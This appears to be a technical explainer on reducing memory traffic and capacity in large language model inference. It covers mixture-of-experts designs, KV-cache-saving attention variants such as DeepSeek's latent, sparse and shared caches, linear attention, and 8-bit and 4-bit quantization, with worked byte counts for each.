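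Elango and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, estimating that Qwen3-235B on an NVL72 rack would spend nine times as long communicating as computing. Most of the gap comes from their assumptions. They count one matrix per expert instead of three, they assume 4-bit arithmetic at twice the 8-bit speed, and Qwen's experts are half as wide as V4-Pro's. With V4-Pro's figures, the ratio of communication time to computing time on the same rack falls from 9 to about 0.9. Communication can therefore dominate or almost disappear depending on how wide a developer makes the experts.

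### Huawei's grouped experts

Huawei designed Pangu Pro MoE around its own Ascend chips. The model has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, with 64 routed experts per layer in eight groups of eight. For each token, the router picks one expert from each group. If each group sits on its own chip, every chip gets the same amount of work whatever the input. This evens out the load but doesn't reduce traffic, because each token goes to every chip, whereas V3's rule limits how many places a token goes.

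Huawei chose the model's dimensions by simulating candidates with 60 to 80 billion parameters on two Ascend products, given each chip's memory bandwidth, capacity and links. In training, grouping cut the imbalance between devices by more than half. Huawei compared the model's test scores with those of other companies' models, which had different training data, so the results can't show whether forcing the router to choose experts from every group makes a model worse. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), on a larger Huawei model, describes a way to balance the load without that constraint. The system predicts the load and moves experts between chips, which improved hardware utilization by 10%.

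Huawei also timed Pangu Pro against dense models on four Ascend cards. With a single user, Pangu took 18.4 milliseconds per token, while a dense model with 32 billion parameters took 16.3, even though Pangu reads half as many weights per token. Reading weights was evidently only part of the work, and the extra time Pangu spent on other work outweighed the saving.

In large batches, Pangu produced 1,148 tokens per second per card, 18% more than the smaller dense model and 97% more than one with 72 billion parameters. The 18% may slightly overstate Pangu's advantage, since Huawei allowed 99 milliseconds per token for Pangu and 86 for the dense model. With 456 users in the batch, practically every expert is in use, so Pangu was reading all 72 billion weights, while the smaller dense model was reading 32 billion. Pangu's lead over that model therefore can't come from reading fewer weights. It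 probably comes from doing half the arithmetic and from having fewer layers, which makes its KV cache about 25% smaller.

### Smaller experts, and more of them

NVIDIA's LatentMoE compresses each token's list of numbers, for example from 4,096 to 1,024, before sending it to the routed experts. The experts work on the shorter list, and the layer then expands their combined result. In this example, each expert has a quarter of the weights, and each token causes a quarter of the traffic. NVIDIA uses part of this saving to have four times as many experts in total. It can then keep the number of experts per token the same, so that the model needs fewer resources to run, or quadruple that number too and get a better model that needs about the same resources as before.

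Elango and colleagues tested the parts separately on models with 16 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. Compressing the lists up to fourfold did not reduce quality as long as the number of experts rose to match. Without the extra experts, quality fell noticeably. The efficient version then matched an ordinary mixture of experts, and the version with more active experts beat it.

They repeated the comparison with 95 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the ordinary mixture scored 29.3%, the better version scored 34.9%, and the efficient version, which has a third fewer active parameters, scored 34.8%. The gains elsewhere were small. The better version raised the mathematics average from 64.4% to 64.9%, while the efficient version lowered it to 63.6% and did slightly worse on common sense. A second comparison,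 on a model with 73 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, showed the same pattern, with larger gains for the better version in mathematics and coding.

The better version should read about as many bytes as the ordinary mixture. On two H100s, it was between 6% slower and 4% faster with 4 to 128 simultaneous requests, and 12% slower with a single request, the case where mixtures have their greatest advantage. So it improved accuracy but saved no bandwidth. NVIDIA has nonetheless adopted the design, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), its report on a released model, presents it as a way to improve "accuracy per byte".

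NVIDIA also projects that a LatentMoE with a trillion parameters would run 1.24 to 3.46 times as fast as an ordinary mixture of experts of equal accuracy. This claim is much weaker, because the speeds come from a private simulator and NVIDIA estimated the size of the ordinary model, 1.35 trillion parameters, from a trend it fitted to dense models with at most 32 billion.

### Mixtures under a fixed memory budget

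For a developer short of memory capacity, a fairer comparison is with a dense model that fills the same memory. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found that the mixture often performs better, even though most of its memory sits idle for any one token, because it can train on more text with the same computing budget. Training takes about 6 × active parameters × training tokens operations, and a mixture has fewer active parameters than a dense model of the same total size.

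They trained more than 280 models and fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = a·Êᵟ·N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Ê is an adjusted count of experts. No model can get a loss below c, and the other letters are fitted constants. The number of experts appears in the exponents because earlier work found that adding experts helps more as training data grows and less as models get larger.

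Researchers trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and two mixtures of experts of the same total size, one with two experts and one with four, using the same amount of compute for each. Both mixtures ended with lower loss than the dense model. They also need less arithmetic per token, by 36% with two experts and 61% with four.

The fitted formula gives the best number of experts for three amounts of memory. A 1 means that a dense model is best.

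| Training operations | 24 GB (a consumer card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Mixtures lose their advantage when memory is small and the training budget is large. This is probably because a small model trained with that much compute has already seen so much text that more adds little, so using every weight for every token helps more. At 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of V3's training budget, a dense model is better if it has to fit on one H100, but a mixture is better if a full server is available.

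The bottom right of the table extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 5 billion parameters. At the two bytes per weight that the table assumes, 640 gigabytes would hold about 320 billion. The calculation also uses smaller KV caches for mixtures, on the assumption that every query head has its own keys and values, which is true of few recent large models.

Other simplifications probably make mixtures look worse than they are. Ludziejewski and colleagues sent each token to a single large expert, and they expect recent designs, which use many small experts, to do better. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds the number of active experts and the proportion of shared ones to the formula, and reports that models with shared experts clearly outperform models without them. The budget at which a dense model overtakes a design like V3's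 may therefore be higher than the table suggests.

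## How do newer forms of attention reduce memory traffic?

A mixture of experts changes how many weights a chip reads but not the size of the KV cache, which makes up most of what the chip reads at long contexts. Changes to attention have cut the cache far more than mixtures of experts have cut the weights read. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports 890 bytes of cache for each token of context, 437 times fewer than in its first model. Most of the changes behind that figure reduce both the cache's size and the bytes a chip reads at each step. Some reduce only one of the two, so a developer short of memory bandwidth might choose a different design from one short of memory capacity.

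### Sharing keys and values between heads

Each layer runs several copies of attention side by side, known as heads, so that a token can look for different kinds of information at once. For ordinary attention, the earlier calculation of Llama 3 70B's cache has this general form:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matches Llama 3 70B in all of these numbers, so it also needs 327,680 bytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B differs only in having 126 layers instead of 80:

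2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

Both results match the sizes that Zhao and colleagues list, and both already include a large saving from grouped-query attention. In the original attention design, every query head has its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads, so that design would need 2.6 megabytes per token, or 344 gigabytes for a context of 131,072 tokens. Grouped-query attention lets eight query heads share each set of keys and values, which reduces the total to the 43 gigabytes in the earlier example.

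In multi-query attention, all the query heads in a layer share the same keys and values. Llama 3 70B would then need only 40,960 bytes per token. Few developers of large models use multi-query attention, partly because it makes the model worse. The memory savings also shrink when a service splits a layer's heads across several chips, as Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) point out in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*. With eight key-value heads per layer on eight chips, each chip stores one head per layer, or 40,960 bytes per token. Multi-query attention has only one key-value head per layer, but every chip needs its own copy, so each chip still stores 40,960 bytes per token, the same as with eight heads.

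### Storing a compressed version

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores something shorter than keys and values. For each token, a layer computes a list of 512 numbers, called the latent, from which it could work out the keys and values of all its heads. It caches the latent and another 64 numbers that record the token's position. V3 has 61 such layers and two bytes per number:

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes

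V3's cache is less than a quarter the size of the Qwen model's and about a seventh the size of the Llama model's, although V3 has more parameters than either.

Expanding every latent into full keys and values at each step would take a great deal of arithmetic, but a rearrangement avoids it. Suppose that the matrix U turns a latent c into a key. The score for a query q is then

q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

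The chip can multiply the query by Uᵀ once and compare the result with all the stored latents directly. For the values, it similarly adds up the latents, weighted by attention, and expands only the sum. So it reads each latent once and uses it as both key and value.

As with multi-query attention, splitting the heads across chips doesn't reduce the cache on each chip, because every head uses the whole latent. If a service splits V3's heads over eight chips, each chip still stores 70,272 bytes per token, compared with 40,960 for Llama 3 70B split the same way. Operators can avoid this by sending different users' conversations to different chips, so that no chip needs a copy of another's cache. But chips with short conversations may then have to wait for the one with the longest.

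### Windows

A layer can also use a sliding window, attending only to the most recent tokens and discarding the keys and values of older ones, so its cache stops growing. Developers usually combine such layers with a few that attend to the whole context, because a model with only sliding-window layers is poor at using information from distant text.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a small model for mathematics and search in which 27 of the 32 layers have an attention window of 128 tokens. If every layer attended to the full context, the cache would take 131,072 bytes per token. With only five such layers, it takes 20,480. At a context of 262,144 tokens, this reduces the total from 34 gigabytes to 5.4, and the 27 windows together add only about 14 megabytes.

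The developers also compared this design with one that needed 7.5 gigabytes and used linear attention (explained below) for most layers. The other design had seven layers with full attention, while this one had five. Those layers account for almost all of the difference in memory, so the comparison isn't evidence that windows need less memory than linear layers.

### Reading only a few past tokens

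*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that keeps the entire cache but reads little of it. Each layer has a small extra component, the indexer, which stores one short key per token. When the model writes a new token, the indexer makes several short queries qⱼ, each with a weight wⱼ, and gives every past token s a score:

score of s = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

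DeepSeek added the indexer to V3.1, which it had already trained. It first froze all the other weights and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which past tokens ordinary attention would weight most heavily. It then switched selection on and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used in V3's original training.

The saving in memory traffic depends on the size of the indexer's keys, because the indexer still reads a key for every past token. If each key has 128 numbers, as in DeepSeek's next model, and each number takes one byte, then with 131,072 tokens of context one layer reads 16.8 megabytes of indexer keys and 2.4 megabytes of selected latents. Without selection, it would read 151 megabytes of two-byte latents. Traffic falls about eightfold. The cache grows by 11%, because it must also hold the indexer's keys, so this sort of sparse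 attention doesn't help a developer who is short of memory capacity.

Selection doesn't always require retraining. *LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) divides an existing model's cache into pages of 16 tokens and stores a compact summary of the keys on each page. At each step, the chip reads the summaries, estimates which pages would get the most attention, and fetches only those. The summaries increase the cache's size by 4% to 10%. On a model with 9 billion parameters and a context of about 512,000 tokens, a decode step took 10.1 milliseconds, compared with 18.0 for the fastest ordinary software. The gain is modest for reading only 0.4% of the tokens because each step also has to read all the summaries and about 18 gigabytes of weights, which selection doesn't reduce.

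Hwang got more out of the method by keeping the full cache in ordinary memory and only the frequently used pages in HBM. The test machine, NVIDIA's GH200, connects a processor with HBM to a second one with ordinary memory. With this arrangement, it could serve 58 users at once with contexts of about 64,000 tokens, compared with 12 before. Total output rose about fourfold, though each user waited longer for each token. Selection can therefore save HBM capacity if the developer can keep the rest of the cache in cheaper memory connected by a fast enough link.

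### Merging neighbouring tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* shortens the cache. A layer stores one entry for each group of neighbouring tokens instead of one per token. Each entry is a weighted average of its group, and the model learns how to weight the tokens separately for each of the entry's 512 numbers. As in V3, the same entry serves as both key and value.

Two kinds of layer alternate. In the first, each entry covers four tokens and also draws on the previous four, so neighbouring entries overlap. An indexer picks which entries to read, 1,024 of them in the larger model, V4-Pro. In the second, each entry covers 128 tokens and the layer reads every entry. Averaging tokens together loses detail, so every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens unmerged.

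The size follows from how DeepSeek stores the numbers. An entry has 448 numbers of one byte and 64 of two bytes, which makes 576 bytes, and an indexer key has 128 numbers of half a byte, which makes 64. A layer that merges four tokens therefore adds (576 + 64) ÷ 4 = 160 bytes per token, and a layer that merges 128 adds 4.5. V4-Pro has 61 layers, about half of each kind:

30 × 160 + 31 × 4.5 ≈ 4,900 bytes per token

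DeepSeek says that at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as V3.2, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 7%. These percentages match the calculated cache sizes if V3.2 also stored most of its latent at one byte per number, which would bring its cache to about 46,800 bytes per token. DeepSeek also says the V4 models' caches are about 2% of the size needed for ordinary attention with eight key-value heads.

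With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache holds 4.9 gigabytes, but by the same arithmetic one decode step reads only about 640 megabytes of it. The indexer accounts for three quarters of that traffic, because it searches through its own keys to find the right entries and the main attention then reads very little.

### Sharing one cache among many layers

V4.1-Flash targets the number of layers, the one term in the formula that the other designs mostly leave unchanged, by sharing caches between layers. The first two of its 40 layers have only a sliding window. DeepSeek divides the other 38 into groups, and layers that share a cache read the entries that one of them computed. Each layer still makes its own queries and keeps its own window of 128 tokens.

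The lower half of the model, which DeepSeek calls the encoder, has three groups of six layers. In each group, the first layer computes a cache with one entry for every two tokens and selects which entries to read. The other five layers reuse both the cache and the selection. The upper half, the decoder, has 20 layers that share a single cache with one entry per token. Every fourth decoder layer selects entries from that cache again, and the layers in between reuse its selection.

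This leaves four caches to store, three of them at half length:

3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token

The main part of an entry has 512 numbers of half a byte each. Numbers this short cover only a narrow range, so each block of 16 also needs a one-byte scale factor, by which the chip multiplies the whole block. The indexer key has 128 half-byte numbers, with one scale factor for every 32:

main entry: 512 ÷ 2 + 512 ÷ 16 = 256 + 32 = 288 bytes

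indexer key: 128 ÷ 2 + 128 ÷ 32 = 64 + 4 = 68 bytes

total: 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

If each of the 38 layers kept its own cache, there would be 29 entries per token, totaling 10,324 bytes. Sharing therefore makes the cache nearly twelve times smaller. DeepSeek used part of this saving to merge fewer tokens into each entry, going from 4 or 128 in V4 to two or none in V4.1-Flash. V4.1-Flash's cache is still about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's, because it has roughly half as many entries per token and each takes a little over half as many bytes.

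Sharing a cache between layers saves capacity but does not by itself save bandwidth. Layers run one after another, and a long cache is too big to keep in the processor's own memory between them, so each layer has to fetch what it needs from HBM again. If 20 layers with full attention shared one cache, they would read it 20 times per token. V4.1-Flash avoids this because each layer reads only 512 selected entries, and most layers skip the search for those entries. The first decoder layer searches the whole context and marks 16,384 promising positions, and any later decoder layer that searches looks only among those.

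For a context of one million tokens, this means reading about 180 megabytes per token, out of 890 stored. Nearly all the data read is indexer keys, which four layers still have to scan in full. DeepSeek counts arithmetic rather than memory reads, and finds that going from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter.

The 890 bytes leave out the sliding windows, which take up the same space however long the context is. At one byte per number, 40 windows of 128 tokens come to about 2.6 megabytes per user. That is as much as the shared caches hold for 2,900 tokens, so in a short chat the windows take up more memory than everything else in the cache. (Between turns, DeepSeek sometimes discards the windows and reconstructs them approximately, which matters for testing.)

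The split into encoder and decoder also reduces the compute needed for prefill. The decoder's cache depends only on the encoder's output, so most of the input skips the upper 20 layers. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

The table shows how much memory the caches take for one user with 131,072 tokens of context, leaving out the windows.

| Model | Main way of saving | Bytes per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
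|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Shared heads | 516,096 | 68 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Shared heads | 327,680 | 43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70,272 | 9.2 GB |
| ZGCM-1 | Windows in 27 of 32 layers | 20,480 | 2.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Merged tokens | About 4,900 | 0.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Caches shared by layers | 890 | 0.12 GB |

An H100 that holds a 70-gigabyte model has 10 gigabytes left over. That is too little for one such user with the Qwen model's cache, and enough for about 80 with V4.1-Flash's. (V4.1-Flash itself is far too large for one H100.)

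### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size state

In linear attention, each head keeps a single matrix, called the state, instead of storing past tokens separately. Each new token changes the state a little, but the state takes up the same space after a million tokens as after ten.

Kimi Delta Attention is the version in Kimi Linear and in its 2026 successor, Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that adopted it, explains the update in words. The layer first lets old information fade by shrinking each row of the state S by its own factor. It looks up the value that the state currently returns for the new token's key k, compares it with the new value v, and writes in the difference:

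S ← S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

Here β sets how much weight the new token gets. To read from the state, the layer computes Sᵀq for a query q. If k has length 1 and β is 1, a query equal to k returns exactly v immediately after the update. In Kimi K3 the matrix is 128 × 128, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It can therefore hold at most 128 values under orthogonal keys, and storing more makes them interfere with one another.

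This is why most developers keep some full attention. The survey *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi Linear found the best balance was three linear layers for every full-attention layer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found from Kimi K3's released configuration that it has nearly the same mix, with 69 linear layers and 24 that use latent attention. *KVBuffer* (2026) names Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 as other hybrid models.

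A hybrid model's cache can be no smaller than what its full-attention layers store. If each of Kimi K3's 24 latent layers stores as much per token as one of V3's, which is 1,152 bytes, together they need 27,648 bytes per token. That is about a quarter of what 93 such layers would need, but still more than five times the size of V4-Pro's cache.

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun, makes this criticism of MiniMax-M1, which had 70 linear-attention layers and 10 with grouped-query attention. Those ten layers alone add 40,960 bytes per token to the key-value cache, more than the 31,232 added by all 61 layers of StepFun's own model, Step-3. MiniMax later went back to full attention in every layer.

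StepFun's figures also show that reading and writing the states adds memory traffic. StepFun calculates that M1 moves 923 megabytes of cache and state per output token at 8,000 tokens of context and 1,930 megabytes at 32,000. Subtracting the traffic from the ten full-attention layers leaves about 590 megabytes in both cases, which is the amount needed to read and write the states of the 70 linear layers in four-byte numbers. If those 70 layers had used the same grouped-query attention as the other ten, they would have needed 286,720 bytes per token of context. The linear layers therefore reduce traffic only when the context is longer than about 2,000 tokens, and they increase it when the context is shorter. For short contexts, *KVBuffer* reads stored keys and values instead of the state.

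The gain is large at very long contexts. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test at one million tokens in which Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per output token and latent attention took 11.48, about six times as long. Kimi Linear keeps full attention in 7 of its 27 layers, so its cache reads should fall by a factor of 3.9 at most, which explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from the larger batches that a smaller cache leaves room for.

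### Doing more work with each byte

Instead of only shrinking the cache, a designer can raise attention's low arithmetic intensity directly. Zadouri and colleagues give a formula for two-byte numbers, which generalizes to

operations per byte ≈ 4g ÷ (m × p)

As before, g is the number of queries that share each key and value, and p is the number of bytes per stored number. The new term m is 2 if the cache holds separate keys and values, and 1 if the same numbers serve as both. With m = 2, this is the limit of 2g/p that Erdil calculated.

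Latent attention reads fewer bytes and does more operations on each one. In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 query heads share one latent, which serves as both key and value, so at one byte per number V3 does 512 operations per byte. Qwen3-235B, in which 16 query heads share each key and value, does 32. V3's ratio is higher partly because it does more arithmetic. By StepFun's count, V3's attention reads 2.7 times fewer bytes than Qwen3-235B's and performs 5.8 times as many operations.

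Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on the chip. The H800 can do 591 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so V3's attention suits it very well. The H20, with its fast memory and weak arithmetic, can do only 74. StepFun designed Step-3's attention to fall in between, at 128 operations per byte, by having 64 query heads share one large key and one large value.

The table gives the shortest time one chip would need to do the attention for a single output token at 32,000 tokens of context, calculated from StepFun's figures. The word in brackets shows which of the two limits determines that time.

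| Chip | Operations per byte at full speed | DeepSeek-V3 | Step-3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H800 | 591 | 0.34 ms (memory) | 0.30 ms (memory) | 0.94 ms (memory) |
| NVIDIA H20 | 74 | 1.99 ms (arithmetic) | 0.44 ms (arithmetic) | 0.79 ms (memory) |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 175 | 2.10 ms (arithmetic) | 0.64 ms (memory) | 1.97 ms (memory) |

V3's attention is about six times slower on the H20 than on the H800, even though the H20 has faster memory. Storing the latents in fewer bytes would not make V3 faster on H20s, because the chip's arithmetic speed limits attention. The smaller cache would still leave room for more users.

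In a test on NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, Step-3 produced 4,039 tokens per second per chip and V3 produced 2,324, with 4,000 tokens of context and at most 50 milliseconds per token. StepFun presents this as a result of designing the model and the serving system together, but the attention design probably explains only a little of Step-3's lead. StepFun estimates that the two models' costs on the H800 are within 8% of each other at 8,000 tokens of context, and attention matters even less at 4,000. More of the lead probably comes from the serving system, which runs attention and the experts on separate groups of chips, and from Step-3's use of a larger share of its experts for each token, which gives each expert a fuller batch.

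Zadouri and colleagues isolate the effect of attention better. They split the latent into two halves, each serving half of the heads. The cache stays the same size, but with two-byte numbers the operations per byte read from memory fall from 256 to 128. An H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. On one H100, their program for the split latent ran about 20% faster than DeepSeek's program for the ordinary latent, and more than twice as fast when the model checked two drafted tokens at once, as in speculative decoding. Speculative decoding relies on idle arithmetic capacity, and the ordinary latent already uses most of it. Checking two tokens doubles the operations per byte, which brings the ordinary latent to 512, well above the H100's limit, but the split latent only to 256.

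The split also solves the copying problem. A test on eight H100s serving 64 users compared DeepSeek's design with one that has eight latents of 256 numbers, one for each chip. The new design stores almost four times as many numbers per token in total, but each chip stores and reads only 320 of them, compared with 576 when every chip needs a full copy of the single latent. It produced up to twice as much output. When prompts varied in length up to 131,000 tokens, it produced about 2.5 times as much as a system that used the single latent and assigned different users to different groups of chips, because in that system the groups with short prompts had to wait for the group with the longest.

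## Why do developers use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers?

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, whereas newer forms of attention mostly reduce how many numbers a chip has to read. It works on weights as well as on the KV cache. Going from 16 bits to 8 or 4 always saves memory, but it speeds up arithmetic only on chips that can multiply the shorter numbers directly. Developers who train in 8 bits benefit mostly from faster arithmetic, while those who release models with 4-bit weights have so far mostly saved memory.

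### Rounding a block of weights

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. It has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits put the possible values closer together. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. DeepSeek's 8-bit format has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and reaches up to 448. The 4-bit format FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the only values it can represent: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Unlike these values, 4-bit integers are evenly spaced.

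These few values cannot cover all the weights in a model, so each small block of weights needs a scale factor, as in V4.1-Flash's cache. Software divides each weight by its block's factor before rounding. In MXFP4, an open industry standard, 32 numbers share a one-byte factor that must be a power of two. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a one-byte factor that can also take values between powers of two, and the whole matrix shares one further factor. Including the block factors, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5. Some integer formats also store an offset, which helps when a block's values are not centred on zero. *QATFactory* (2026) describes a format with one offset for every 32 weights.

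If the largest weight in a block is 0.42, NVFP4 maps it to 6, so the scaling factor is 0.42 ÷ 6 = 0.07. A weight of 0.16 in the same block becomes 0.16 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 2.29, which rounds to 2, and the chip later reads it as 2 × 0.07 = 0.14. In MXFP4, the factor has to be 1/8, because 1/16 would turn 0.42 into 6.72, which is out of range. For integers from −7 to 7, the factor is 0.42 ÷ 7 = 0.06.

| Original weight | NVFP4 | MXFP4 | 4-bit integer |
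|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.375 | −0.36 |
| −0.26 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.1875 | 0.18 |
| 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.0625 | −0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.0625 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

MXFP4 does worst here because its coarse scale factor leaves the values ±4 and ±6 unused. Integers do best because these weights are spread fairly evenly. FP4 has finer steps near zero, so it suits blocks in which most weights are much smaller than the largest.

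A single outlier can make the other weights in its block much less accurate. If the largest weight were 4.2 instead of 0.42, the NVFP4 scale factor would be 0.7. Five of the other seven weights would round to zero, and the other two would both become −0.35. Shorter blocks limit this error to fewer weights, but they need more scale factors.

### Memory savings and faster arithmetic

The dense model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and 37 in MXFP4. On an H100, using MXFP4 leaves 43 gigabytes for KV caches instead of 10, and raises the limit for a single user from 48 tokens per second to 90. Both benefits remain even if the chip has to expand each weight to 8 or 16 bits before multiplying, as long as it does so after fetching the weight from HBM.

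4-bit numbers speed up arithmetic only on chips that can multiply them directly. NVIDIA introduced this ability with Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the GB200 runs FP4 arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and the GB300 runs it three times as fast. The H800, H20 and H200 belong to the generation before Blackwell and have no FP4 arithmetic, so a Chinese developer using them saves memory with 4-bit weights but no computing time. Even on newer chips, both numbers being multiplied must be 4-bit to get the speedup. *DeepSeek-V4* pairs 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations (the intermediate results that layers pass on), which runs no faster on existing hardware than using 8 bits for both. DeepSeek says future chips could make the combination a third more efficient.

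DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 4-bit numbers for arithmetic in one place and only for storage in another. Its indexer, which picks the past tokens to read, multiplies 4-bit queries by 4-bit keys, so on a suitable chip it saves memory capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic time. The main cache also stores values in 4 bits, but the chip expands them before attention uses them. There, the 4-bit format halves the bytes stored and read compared with V4's main entries but doesn't speed up the multiplications.

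Expanding the values first also gave DeepSeek more choice of format. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, other formats were more accurate for the indexer, but DeepSeek used MXFP4 so that the indexer would run on as many kinds of chip as possible. For the main cache, DeepSeek could use a layout close to NVFP4 on any chip. It left out the scaling factor for the whole matrix because the cached values cannot exceed about 22.6 and the format can represent values up to 2,688. DeepSeek kept the sliding windows in 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding. It describes the loss from the 4-bit cache only as "marginal".

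### Rounding after training or during it

The simplest method, post-training quantization, is to train a model in 16 bits and round the weights at the end. If that damages the model too much, developers use quantization-aware training, in which the software keeps a precise master copy of each weight but computes the model's output with the rounded version. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the weight seems to have no effect on the output and the software can't tell how to adjust it. The usual solution is to ignore the rounding when calculating the correction, then apply the correction to the master copy. In the NVFP4 example, the weight 0.16 counts as 0.14 until many small corrections have raised it above 0.175, when it starts to count as 0.21.

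Low-precision training is cheaper because the chip multiplies numbers with fewer bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) points out that quantization-aware training of the weights alone does not bring this saving, because the chip still multiplies in high precision.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits

DeepSeek trained V3 with most of the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits, which in theory doubles their speed compared with BF16. Training is usually limited by compute, so the speedup helps more than the memory savings. DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes this difference as within the range of random variation between runs. This is a good result, but it comes from the smaller models, not from a comparison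 with a 16-bit copy of V3.

DeepSeek kept attention, the routers, the normalization steps, and the first and last parts of the model in higher precision, along with the master weights, which take up 32 bits each. Training in 8 bits therefore saves much less memory than halving the size of every number would, although DeepSeek also stored many activations in 8 bits.

When the H800 multiplied 8-bit matrices, it kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up the products. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce this error, DeepSeek moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It applied its scale factors at the same point, because the chip had no built-in way to use a separate factor for each small block. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts in 8 bits, which reduced traffic on the slow links, but kept the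 returning results in 16 bits to protect accuracy.

### Four-bit experts

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use MXFP4 only for the weights of their routed experts. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a model that follows the same approach, explains that the experts contain most of the parameters and account for most of the memory traffic during decode. The point about traffic holds for large batches. In a model with V3's proportions, putting the routed experts in MXFP4 and everything else in 8 bits would cut the size by 46%, from 671 gigabytes to 364, and would cut a large batch's traffic by about as much. For a single user, only 20 of the 37 gigabytes read per token are routed experts, so the data read would fall by a quarter, to about 28 gigabytes.

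DeepSeek introduced 4-bit experts in V4 with quantization-aware training, which it began after pretraining. The software rounds each master weight to MXFP4, which loses some information, and then expands it to 8 bits for the calculation. The expansion is exact because the 8-bit format has two more exponent bits, which can absorb the differences between the scale factors of neighbouring blocks. DeepSeek checked that those differences were small enough for this to work, and could then reuse its 8-bit training software unchanged. It uses the 4-bit weights themselves for serving and for generating answers during reinforcement learning.

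V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them in experts. Storing the experts at 4.25 bits per parameter instead of 8 reduces the memory they need from about 1,600 gigabytes to about 850. They then fit on a server with eight H200s, with over 250 gigabytes left for caches.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, chose 4-bit integers for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, also with quantization-aware training. Its successor, K2.5, has a trillion parameters and takes up about 595 gigabytes in 4-bit integers, according to *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026). That just fits in the 640 gigabytes of a server with eight H100s. K2.6 combines 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, according to *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, a page for a converted version of the model. Software can expand the 4-bit integers before the chip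 calculates with them, so the chip doesn't need to support 4-bit arithmetic. The format therefore suits older processors, and all of its benefit comes from lower demands on memory.

Moonshot then switched to MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations for *Kimi K3*, and trained the model to work with these formats starting at supervised fine-tuning, the stage where it learns from example answers. At 4.25 bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,500 gigabytes. Eight Rubin chips could hold the model at that size, but not at 8 bits per parameter.

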